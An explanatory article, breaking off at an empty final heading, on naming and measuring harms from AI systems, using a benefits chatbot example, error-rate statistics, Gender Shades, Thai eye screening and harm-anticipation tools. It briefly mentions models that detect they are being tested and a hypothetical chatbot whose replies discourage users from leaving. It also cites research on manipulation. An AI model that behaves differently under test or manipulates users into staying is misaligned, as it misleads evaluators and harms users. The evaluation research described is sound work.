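# Naming harms before testing AI systems, and measuring them in real use

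## Basic terms: harms, risks, tests and rates

Organisations that build, buy or regulate AI systems test them for harm as well as skill. A city may want to know whether a fraud-detection program singles out immigrants, or a hospital whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours in some patients. Before testing starts, somebody must specify what the harm is, who would suffer it and what observation would count as the harm occurring. Two careful teams can get very different numbers from the same system because they made these choices differently. The terms used to describe these choices come mostly from statistics, risk management and the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly.

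In an invented example, a benefits office puts a chatbot on its website. People applying for housing support ask it questions, including when their papers are due, and it sometimes gives the wrong date.

The wrong date is a system error. The harm is the loss or injury it may cause, such as a month without support. An applicant who checks the date against the office's letter encounters the error but suffers no harm. In a real case of system error, New York City's MyCity chatbot gave illegal advice in several areas of regulation. *CIVI* (2026), a study of how AI models answer questions about government services, cites that episode and says official information has "near-zero tolerance for error".

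NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The consequences can be welcome, but when they are harmful, the risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. At the benefits office, a deadline given three days too early makes an applicant hurry, while one given three days too late can cost the applicant a month's money. The second error therefore carries the greater risk even if the chatbot makes both equally often.

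### From a feared harm to something countable

The affected group is the people who would be harmed, whether or not they use the system. For example, a child can be harmed when a parent's claim lapses, even though the child never used the chatbot. NIST also notes that communities can be harmed without being direct users, and that the same harm can affect sub-groups differently.

Applicants who write in a second language are an obvious concern. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three leading models of the time and found that inaccurate answers and other failings were more common for users with weaker English. Newer models still show a language gap. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put the same 150 voter questions to six chatbots in English and in Spanish. Overall,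 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones, and every model did worse in Spanish. They asked each question only once and picked states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the figures can't be taken as estimates for the whole country. A voter writing in Spanish is also not quite the same as an applicant struggling in the office's own language. Still, the two studies give the office good reason to count second-language applicants separately from the start.

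A worry such as "the chatbot misleads applicants" is too vague to measure directly. Social scientists call the thing they want to measure a construct, and the formula that turns observations into a number representing it is a metric. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe how evaluators get from a loose concept to numbers: they narrow the concept to an explicit definition, build an instrument such as a set of scoring rules, and only then apply it. *Position* recommends debating the definition separately from the instrument, partly because people with no technical training can join the first debate. An applicant can tell the office what counts as being misled without knowing anything about scoring software.

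A metric can be calculated correctly and still fail to measure its construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages a claimant received within a rolling one-month period. Someone who earned £1,000 a month might be paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. If both payments fell within one period, the system would calculate the claimant's monthly income as £2,000 and cut the benefit, even though the total was two months' wages.

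The office needs a definition that two clerks would apply in the same way to the same dialogue. It could define a wrong answer as any stated deadline later than the last day on which the office accepts the papers. This leaves out dates that are too early and omissions, such as when the chatbot gives the right date but fails to mention a form due a week before. Leaving out omissions is a large decision. De la Fuente and colleagues gave them their own category, for answers with a correct core that could still lead a voter to miss a deadline, and scored outdated answers and invented deadlines separately. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or plainly inaccurate. Including incomplete and unclear answers raises the figure to 29%.

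### What to divide by

The denominator of a rate is the set of cases it covers. In its first months the chatbot holds 24,000 dialogues, and staff who read them all find 32 wrong answers about deadlines. The error rate is 32 in 24,000, or 0.13% of all dialogues. But many applicants ask only about opening hours. If deadlines come up in 8,000 of the dialogues, the chatbot makes an error in 0.40% of the dialogues where it could have made one. Both rates are correct. The first is useful to an office that wants to forecast how many errors to expect in a month, and the second to an applicant who is about to ask about a deadline.

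Even a simple count of conversations can be unreliable. TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, audited the agency's chat services in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). As FedScoop reported, the auditors found no reliable metrics for the use of these services. One statistical report showed a human assistor handling up to 603 live chats at once, although the agency's cap was three.

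Next, the office splits its 24,000 dialogues by group. Second-language applicants had 4,000 dialogues and 12 wrong answers, a rate of 0.30%. The other applicants had 20,000 dialogues and 20 wrong answers, a rate of 0.10%. Such a difference between groups is called a disparity, and here the rate for second-language applicants is three times as high. The overall rate of 0.13% does not show this disparity, and it is close to the lower rate because five in six dialogues come from the other applicants. The overall rate also depends on the mix of users. If second-language applicants had half the dialogues, it would rise to 0.20% without any change in the chatbot.

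Published tests often report only an overall figure. *CIVI* criticizes evaluations of AI answers on civic questions for reporting accuracy only in aggregate. The disparity can be expressed as a tripling or as a gap of 0.20 percentage points. For decisions about people, there are also competing formulas for fairness, which matter in the case of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model.

Twelve and twenty are small counts, so chance could have affected them. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The interval is about 0.16% to 0.52% for second-language applicants and about 0.06% to 0.15% for the others. These ranges do not quite overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the disparity, though its exact size remains uncertain. AI evaluations often omit such ranges. Wilson, Kang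 and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results included no estimate of variability.

### What rate is acceptable

Whether 0.30% is high depends partly on the baseline, which is the rate of the same harm without the system. The office has no direct count of harms, so it compares the errors that may lead to them. Suppose its clerks, answering the same questions by telephone, give a date that is too late in 0.15% of calls, and the office decides that the chatbot may do no worse. The chatbot's overall rate of 0.13% is within that limit, as is its rate for first-language applicants, but its rate of 0.30% for second-language applicants is double the limit.

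The baseline may differ by group. If the clerks gave second-language callers a wrong date in 0.40% of calls, the chatbot would serve those callers better than the clerks did, but still worse than it serves everyone else. The office cannot use statistics to decide whether that is good enough. NIST asks for a human baseline wherever a system replaces human work, but warns that one is hard to construct because machines carry out tasks differently from people. It leaves the acceptable rate to the law, the sector and the organisation's risk tolerance.

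### Errors in the counting

Few offices can afford to have staff read every dialogue. A more likely arrangement is a checking program that flags suspicious dialogues for a person to look at, and the program makes mistakes of its own. A "positive" is simply a case that it flags. Because the staff in the example have read all 24,000 dialogues, they can compare the program's flags with the truth:

| | Wrong deadline in the dialogue | No wrong deadline | Total |
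|---|---|---|---|
| **Program flags it** | 28 true positives | 240 false positives | 268 |
| **Program does not flag it** | 4 false negatives | 23,728 true negatives | 23,732 |
| **Total** | 32 | 23,968 | 24,000 |

The columns show that the program catches 28 of the 32 wrong answers and wrongly flags only 1% of the sound dialogues. But the top row shows that only 28 of its 268 flags are correct, about one in ten. This is because sound dialogues outnumber bad ones by about 750 to one, so 1% of them is far more than all the wrong answers together. Anyone quoting a "false positive rate" therefore has to give its denominator, because "1% of sound dialogues" and "90% of flags" both describe the same 240 cases.

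An office that treated every flag as correct would report an error rate of 1.12%, more than eight times the true rate. Researchers who know how often a detector errs can correct for it, as in the work on chatbot users at risk of suicide. In other settings, a false positive can itself lead to harm, for example when a flag sends a police officer after the wrong person.

### Why rare harms need large samples

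Suppose that before launch the supplier had tested the chatbot on 500 dialogues with second-language applicants and found no wrong deadlines. This result would not show that the chatbot was safe. If the true rate of dialogues with a wrong deadline is *p* and the dialogues are independent, the chance that *n* dialogues contain no wrong deadlines is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the true rate of 0.30%, the chance of finding none in 500 dialogues is 22%.

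The rule of three gives the highest rate that a clean result cannot rule out with 95% confidence. If the chance of a clean run is 5%, then (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the left side is close to −*np*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, a sample of *n* would contain at least one event more than 95% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication. For the supplier's 500 dialogues, the rule gives a maximum rate of 0.6%, four times the office's limit.

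*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* defines *n* as the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. If deadlines came up in only a third of the 500 dialogues, *n* for deadline answers is about 167, not 500, and the ceiling for those answers is 1.8%. Asking one question in 500 slightly different wordings doesn't produce 500 independent trials either.

The rule can also give the sample size needed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.15%, the office needs 3/0.0015, or 2,000, dialogues from each group without a single wrong answer. A random 2,000 from all applicants would include only about 333 from second-language applicants. Even if none of those contained a wrong answer, the rate for that group could still be as high as 0.9%. To reach 2,000 from second-language applicants by random sampling, the office would have to collect 12,000 dialogues in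 all, so it does better to recruit these applicants on purpose.

Two thousand dialogues is the bare minimum. If the chatbot gives one wrong answer, the test no longer shows that its error rate is below the limit, and the office would need about 3,200 dialogues in total, with no second error, to show it. A chatbot whose true error rate was half the limit would get through 2,000 dialogues without an error only 22% of the time, so a test of this size would usually reject it even though it deserved to pass.

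The same calculations apply to the safety tests that AI companies publish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a system has a harm rate of 1%, requiring 299 clean prompts keeps its chance of passing below 5%. For a rate of one in 1,000, the rule of three gives about 3,000 prompts, but AdvBench, one of the public test sets that Kaur examines, has only 520. Kaur defends such tests for common harms, where a clean result is real evidence. For very rare harms, a clean result provides little evidence. If one candidate harm rate is double another and the higher is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower.

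### Before release, in the field and in use

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before a system goes into use. In the simplest case, the office's supplier writes 2,000 questions about deadlines, runs them through the chatbot and scores the answers. This is inexpensive and puts no applicant at risk. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call such testing valuable in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, but point out that most of it takes place under controlled conditions. Applicants rarely write questions as tidy as a supplier's. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, and some models have detected that they were being tested.

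A field test is a planned measurement under real or realistic conditions of use. The NIST (2025) glossary distinguishes field tests, which involve human testers in realistic settings, from "model testing", which uses a fixed set of prompts. Before or after release, the office might invite several hundred applicants to use the chatbot for their own claims, with a clerk checking every date before anyone acts on it. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) want such tests to run over several sessions, days or weeks apart, so that evaluators can see how people adapt to a system and what they do with its answers. Infrastructure for such tests is scarce, and they take more time and money than running stored questions.

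Monitoring is continuing measurement after a system enters use, and the 24,000 dialogues came from it. It provides the large samples of real questions needed to measure rare harms, but it finds errors only after the chatbot has given them to people. It also covers only what the logs contain. The logs show that 32 applicants received a wrong deadline, but to learn how many of them lost money, the office would have to match those dialogues with its claims files and see whose papers came in late.

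## Why harms must be named for particular groups before a test is designed

Several groups of researchers think an organization like the benefits office should decide what to count before it launches a chatbot, rather than after complaints arrive. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) describe a test in which evaluators first choose a harm, then settle on a metric, take measurements and judge the result. They call this directed evaluation, as opposed to exploratory evaluation, in which people probe a system without a fixed target. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) add that testing made other industries safer because it tracked real-world risks. Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to specify the setting in which a system will be used before they test it there,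 and point to a process from the Alan Turing Institute that begins by identifying the groups most likely to suffer. Wilson and colleagues write that assessors in risk science start by working with experts to list credible consequences, including some that have never occurred.

The case for naming harms to particular groups before designing a test rests on four claims. A test can only measure a stated event within a stated set of cases, not harm in general. The same error hurts some people more than others, and an average hides this difference. If nobody records data about a group, that data may be impossible to recover later. Evaluators who fix the measure in advance cannot later choose whichever one makes the result look best. The evidence for these claims varies in strength and is weakest for the last.

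### Turning a harm into an event

Judging harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. If an applicant hears the wrong date from the chatbot and loses a month's money, the chatbot has harmed them only if the money would otherwise have arrived. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) presents a statistical framework for estimating harm despite this difficulty, and points out that users of such methods must also decide whether to assess harm in aggregate or for each individual. If the chatbot saves ten applicants from missing a deadline and causes five others to miss theirs, it does good in aggregate but still harms five people.

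The baseline for comparison matters as much. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much more harm a person can do with an AI model than with conventional tools. A model that repeats dangerous instructions from a library book might fail a test of its outputs but add almost no harm by this measure.

Even an event that can be counted may not be the harm itself. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and the severity of that harm. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the model did the right thing with a given input, such as a question about a drug dose. The evaluator can count bad answers this way but can't tell whether anyone takes the wrong dose.

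Vague definitions cause worse problems. Weidinger's 2023 paper recounts a critique of tests for harmful stereotypes in language models. The test designers had treated stereotyping as an association between pairs of words, but some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what a safety test measured and what claims that supports. A score that counts innocuous pairs as stereotypes supports very few claims about harm.

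This first claim holds only for tests that produce a number. Interviews with applicants don't need a denominator, and they could reveal a harm that nobody at the office had thought of. But the office could not use them to measure how common that harm was.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A project in Thailand shows how a test can leave out some patients. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Google had trained a deep-learning model to find the disease in photographs of the eye, and *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the model with human graders on 25,326 images from the Thai national screening programme. All of these images were "gradable", meaning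 clear enough to assess, so the comparison could not show what would happen to patients with unclear photographs.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven Thai clinics. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly and in poor light, and put the model's laboratory accuracy at 90%. According to Fudzilla, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. If it grades 90% of readable photographs correctly but rejects one in five, only 72 of every 100 photographs yield a correct result.

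*AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) describes how this affected nurses and patients. Overworked nurses had to retake photographs, which lengthened visits, and slow internet connections made this worse. A false positive could distress patients and make them take time off work for an appointment at a clinic further from home. Okolo argues that the developers should have learned how the clinics worked before deployment. But Okolo also reports that the researchers had done some fieldwork beforehand, so visiting the clinics was not enough. A more useful test would have measured, for example, what share of everyone who came for screening left without a result.

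The model itself performed well. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened sight, the system was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. The false positives that concerned Okolo did occur, but they were no more common than with the specialists. About 21% of the system's positive findings were false, compared with 24% of theirs.

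This trial overlapped with the fieldwork, so the two studies do not show a failure that was later fixed. They also measured different things. Nearly a third of the patients in the trial received a referral, for reasons that included ungradable images, poor eyesight and retinal disease. Google has since expanded the programme. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that more than 200,000 patients have been screened, and advises developers to use training data that reflect the variety of real patients and real image quality.

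Chatbots have shown a similar gap between the lab and ordinary use. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reported that chatbots identified medical issues with 95% accuracy in the lab. Volunteers who consulted the chatbots themselves got worse results than with a Google search, because of how they wrote their prompts. Those were older models, and newer ones may handle badly worded questions better.

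### What an average hides

A group can suffer more from a system for several reasons. Its members may encounter the system more often, the system may make more errors with them, or each error may cost them more. In its simplest form, the expected harm to one person is:

*uses of the system × errors per use × loss per error*

An overall error rate measures only how often a system errs, averaged over everyone. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an investigation which found that US police were more likely to stop African Americans and run face recognition searches on them. If police search for one group's faces three times as often as another's, a system that errs equally often with both will still produce three times as many errors for the first group.

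*Gender Shades* measured errors per use in three commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. Before testing the programs, Buolamwini and Gebru examined two collections of faces that researchers already used for testing. One was IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse. Of its 500 people, 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries where women held a large share of the seats. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set. The programs misclassified the following shares of each group:

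| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| **Darker-skinned women** | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| **Darker-skinned men** | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| **Lighter-skinned women** | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| **Lighter-skinned men** | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have hidden much of the disparity. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

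The older collection, IJB-A, would have hidden more of the problem. With the same error rate for each group but IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%. An evaluator who checked the 22 darker-skinned women separately would have expected about five errors. The 95% confidence interval for five errors in 22 runs from roughly 8% to 45%, which is too wide to give a useful estimate of the problem's size.

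Picture quality could not account for the whole disparity. Photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for the South African photographs, which were of comparable quality to the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were still between 23.8% and 36.0%. *Gender Shades* measured these errors but not any harm that followed from them.

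Naming particular groups is more important because there are too many to test, though a sceptic can raise their number as an objection. Six yes-or-no traits already define 64 combinations. At the 2,000 clean dialogues per group that the benefits office needed, testing them all would take 128,000 dialogues. The office can't do this, so it has to choose which groups to test, and it needs a reason for its choice before it recruits anyone.

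### Data that nobody recorded

The photo collection IJB-A had no labels for skin type, so Buolamwini and Gebru added them afterwards. One of them went through the images and assigned each person a type on a six-point scale used by dermatologists. But they could not add women whom the collection had left out. An earlier NIST report on gender classification had a similar gap, because it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

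Outside evaluators can also lack data about the system's decisions. The gender classifiers from Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", without a probability, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not work out how a different cut-off would have changed the errors for each group.

It is right to claim only that the data may be lost, because a later evaluator can sometimes recover the missing information from other records that survive. The benefits office, for example, might guess from its logs who was writing in a second language, but some guesses would be wrong, and it could not guess at all once it had deleted the logs.

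Weidinger's 2023 paper warns that measuring sensitive traits can put communities at risk, and that fixed categories misrepresent identities that are fluid or disputed. Some communities may prefer to stay out of a test if taking part means surveillance. The office can avoid part of these risks by asking volunteers about their first language and adding nothing to anyone else's file. If a community declines to take part, evaluators should respect that, but then nobody will know before release how the system treats its members. The same gap in knowledge can result from oversight, as it did for parents in the tests of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model.

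### Settling on the measure first

Evaluators of hiring tools can choose from many fairness metrics. Wilson and colleagues examined 21 common ones, only one of which could quantify the probability of an unfair outcome. If 20 independent metrics each had a 90% chance of revealing a real disparity, the chance that at least one would miss it would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers this figure, but an evaluator who sees all the results before choosing a metric will often find one that misses the disparity.

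Thresholds can be chosen just as freely. Under one common rule, a hiring outcome is unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Wilson and colleagues note that the 80% figure comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no empirical evidence shows it to be better than 70% or 90%. An employer that selects 60% of one group and 45% of another has a ratio of 75%, which fails at a threshold of 80% but passes at 70%.

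There is little direct evidence that committing to a plan in advance helps. Schwartz and colleagues list pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, among several reforms in the social and behavioural sciences that "have led to varying levels of improvement". This is weak support for pre-registration. Registration must also come early enough to constrain the researchers. The registry number of the Thai eye trial appears to contain the date 2 September 2019, almost nine months after screening began. The trial may well have followed an earlier plan, but a registration that late could not prove it.

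Committing to a measure in advance is in tension with the recommendation in Weidinger's 2025 paper that evaluators refine their metrics over time, much as European regulators expanded crashworthiness to cover the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. An office that may never change its measure could be stuck with a bad one. The sensible compromise is to report the promised measure whatever the result, label any later additions as such, and adopt the better measure for the next round.

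A fixed measure can also become a target, and according to Goodhart's law it then stops being a good measure. For example, a supplier who knows the office's 2,000 questions can tune the chatbot to answer them. Weidinger and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers should not see or run the tests used to assure the public of a system's safety. The office can publish its definition of a wrong answer without publishing the questions.

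### Nobody can foresee everything

Supporters of directed evaluation concede that evaluators cannot test for failures they have not anticipated. Weidinger's 2023 paper acknowledges this limit and adds that it is worse for general-purpose systems, because nobody knows who will use them or for what. In medicine too, some side effects are almost impossible to predict before a drug or vaccine is in use, especially in groups that the trials neglected. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped researchers discover myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

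The myocarditis case supports the objection, but it also shows that foresight can still help. The pattern would have been much harder to see if nobody had decided in advance that reports should include age and sex, and making that decision didn't require predicting the side effect.

In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, says that companies that claim they can't foresee harms are really saying "we can't anticipate everything, so we are not going to at all". Even an incomplete list of possible harms is better than none. Hammond suggests looking at past incidents, questioning the assumptions behind a product and asking future users to write scenarios. *RiskLens* (2026) describes software that helps designers with this kind of work.

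Foresight is hard early in a technology's life, when its makers can easily change the design but know little about the harms it will cause. Later they know far more, but changes are difficult because people have built their work around the technology. Both Weidinger papers cite this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. The 2023 paper suggests that software eases it a little, since developers can update a system after release, and recommends evaluating the system at several points in its life.

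However, an update protects only later users. Doctors in the vaccine case did identify the risk afterwards, so Okolo's claim that risk identification "is not something that can be done retroactively" is too strong, but some patients had already been ill by then. The best response to the dilemma is to take the steps that need little effort early, such as naming groups and deciding what to record, and to expect to revise the list.

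### What a list leaves out

A list of harms may do damage even if every item belongs on it, because evaluators stop looking once they have worked through it. The history of bias tests is good evidence for this worry. Researchers built two test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, for a narrow problem, which was whether a language program linked pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way. Other researchers then used the sets to assess "bias" in large AI models generally. When image generators arrived, prominent tests of those also looked at gender and occupation. Weidinger and colleagues traced this history in 2023 and concluded that the narrow definition used for text had influenced how evaluators measured the same broad harm in images.

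The people who write the list of harms can also narrow it. *ECHO* (2025) warns that their judgement may be biased, and argues that the harm depends on the field of use and a person's role in it. A nurse, a patient and a hospital manager would each write a different list for the Thai eye-screening system. *Gender Shades* was limited by its use of the programs' two categories, male and female, which Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged do not address transgender identities.

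Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing down what they left out and why, and by checking whether different measures of the same harm agree. They can also invite people in different roles to add to the list, though this does not guarantee that anyone will act on the additions. A completed list can also make a project that should not go ahead look respectable, an objection that arose over Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. But evaluators who keep no list still have priorities, and those are harder for outsiders to criticise.

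### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms build up over many conversations. A person who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may start to see less of their friends, or stop making decisions without it, even though no single reply would fail a safety test. Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's replies gently discourage the user from ending the conversation. Someone who receives 40 replies a day would get about 12 of these in a month, and the effect of each may depend on the earlier ones.

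By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, according to figures in Weidinger's 2025 paper. This is partly for practical reasons. A study of dependence on a chatbot takes months and needs willing participants, as well as a comparison with similar people who did not use it. Even then, the cause may be hard to establish. The 2023 paper gives the example of social media and eating disorders in teenagers, where people suspected a link long before there was evidence for it.

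This objection isn't fatal, because evaluators can also name slow harms that are hard to count and then work out how to measure them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts manipulative cues in what the model writes and runs an experiment to see whether participants change their beliefs and behaviour. It includes outcomes too mild to be significant harms, since small effects on individuals may add up to a large effect on society. If the cues predict the changes in belief and behaviour, evaluators could use them as a quick warning sign before release.

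Counting people instead of replies is just as clearly useful for measuring dependence. An evaluator could ask what share of users report after three months that they see less of their friends, and compare it with the share in a similar group without the chatbot. Some participants will drop out, and a company under pressure to release its next model may well skip such a study, so the objection still fairly describes what evaluators usually do.

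### Watching without a list

Open-ended observation may find more than any amount of planning. Beede and colleagues learned about the Thai clinics by watching nurses and talking to them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic had its model Claude assess its own conversations, the assessments revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The work on predicting misbehaviour rates from real conversations also uncovered a misbehaviour that nobody had named.

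Observers who aren't looking for a particular harm can therefore discover harms that directed tests would miss, and they can do so before release. A supplier could let twenty applicants try the chatbot in a supervised room and watch where they get confused. But observers can't say how often a harm occurs, or whether it is becoming rarer, until it has been defined. Suppose they notice that several applicants misread a correct date because the chatbot puts the month first. The office can then define that misreading and consider which group it affects, perhaps people who learned to write the day first. In the next test, it can count the misreadings among that group and compare the rate with the rate when a clerk gives the date by telephone.

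## Methods for foreseeing harms before release

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, requires a working system, as does watching applicants struggle with a chatbot. Other methods need only a description of the planned system, so a team can use them while the design is still easy to change. These methods produce a list of possible harms, which the team then has to sort and test.

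### Failure analysis

Safety engineers use a method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). As Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, summarise it, developers list the ways a system could fail and then think through the effects, causes and remedies. Engineers usually go through the system part by part. For the benefits office's chatbot, one row might read:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Cause | Remedy |
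|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store of official rules | Contains last year's deadline | Applicant files late and loses a month's support | Nobody updated it after a rule change | A clerk checks all dates after every rule change |

Many teams also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The scores are often guesses, so the result is less precise than it looks.

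Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is worse at finding harms that occur when every part is working. If a benefits chatbot answers so well that applicants stop visiting an adviser, some may never hear about a second benefit they could claim. An engineer going through the parts would probably miss this, because nothing has failed.

### Workshops and scenario writing

An ethical matrix is a table with a row for each stakeholder (a person or organisation with something at stake) and a column for each principle or problem. Researchers first developed it to think about biotechnology in food production. In a workshop, participants discuss the cells one at a time and the organisers write down their concerns. In the cell for "applicants' children" and "wrong deadline", for example, a parent might describe what a month without support would mean at home. Affected people can also object to the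 whole project, as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients did with the city's welfare fraud model.

Scenario writing gives participants more freedom. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) describes a scenario as a short story with a time and place, characters who have motives, and a plot. In that study, a language model wrote stories about harms from AI in news media. Each was about 300 words long and set in the United States in 2029. The prompt ruled out solutions and closing analysis to keep the stories focused on the harm.

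*Anticipating Impacts* (2023) collected scenarios about AI in the news from several stakeholder groups. In some scenarios, characters spread fake news on purpose or failed to foresee a malfunction. In others, news organisations caused harm by turning to AI when they were short of money. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could have found the malfunctions, but it has no obvious way to account for a news organisation's finances.

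Organisations often collect such concerns on an impact assessment form, but there is little evidence about how well the forms work. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, had teams complete one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot. It concluded that the forms could help people imagine harms, but noted that few researchers had tested them.

### AHA! and Farsight

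A matrix with ten stakeholders and sixteen kinds of failure has 160 cells, too many for most workshops. AHA! was an early attempt to fill the cells with help from a language model, in this case GPT-3, which is now several generations old. For a program that screens job applicants, it worked as follows:

1. The user described the program and chose the kinds of failure to consider.
2. GPT-3 suggested stakeholders, such as the applicant, the hiring manager and the applicant's family, and the user corrected the list.
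3. AHA! built a matrix of stakeholders and failures. Buçinca and colleagues combined four distinctions: whether the error was a false positive or a false negative, whether it happened once or repeatedly, whether it was egregious or of unstated severity, and whether the prompt named a type of harm. This gave 2^4, or 16, columns.
4. For each cell, AHA! wrote an unfinished vignette, which is a short fictional scenario. One asked the reader to imagine being a qualified applicant whom the program had rejected, and to explain how this might harm them.
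5. Three crowd workers completed each vignette, and GPT-3 completed it three times.
6. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into types of harm.

Buçinca and colleagues used AHA! to collect 4,113 answers from 98 crowd workers about possible harms from five imaginary systems. Only 7% of the answers were nonsense or described no harm. The type of error affected which harms people described. For programs that look for toxic language, false negatives produced more answers about demeaning or stereotyping people, while false positives produced more about lost jobs and opportunities. Whether the error happened once or repeatedly made no clear difference, possibly because the two versions of a vignette differed by little more than a plural. AHA! was therefore not much help in foreseeing harms that build up slowly.

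Crowd workers and GPT-3 together found more types of harm than either did alone. In the hiring example, the crowd found an average of 11.1 types per stakeholder, GPT-3 found 10.9, and the combined set contained 13.6. But the combined set had twice as many answers, which would probably have raised the count even if every answer had come from the crowd.

Nine professionals in responsible AI listed harms themselves before looking at AHA!'s list. All nine found sensible harms on it that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators. Several worried that the tool replaced the work of thinking up harms with sorting through hundreds of them, and some wanted teams to see AHA!'s list only after making their own.

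Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with a comparison group in *Farsight*. Farsight runs inside the software in which people write prompts for AI products. It shows them news about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, stakeholders and harms, which they can edit. The experiment assigned 14 participants to each of three tools: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a guide that combined existing advice. Participants listed harms without help for an email summariser before using their tool, and for an article summariser afterwards.

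The Farsight group listed 2.42 more harms on average the second time, the Farsight Lite group listed 3.00 more, and the guide group listed 0.14 fewer. These tests compared each group with its own starting point, not with the guide group. In a separate comparison, 28 participants who used both the guide and one version of Farsight listed about four more harms with Farsight.

Longer lists are not necessarily better. Seven raters, who did not know which tool a harm came from, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not clearly change. The raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Scores this unreliable could easily hide a change in quality, and they are also a reason to distrust the multiplied scores in an FMEA.

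Before using Farsight, most participants began with what the product might get wrong, much as in an FMEA. Farsight led more of them to begin with who would use the product and how, and more to consider people who never used it. However, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that biases in a language model's training data may carry over into the harms it suggests.

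### ECHO

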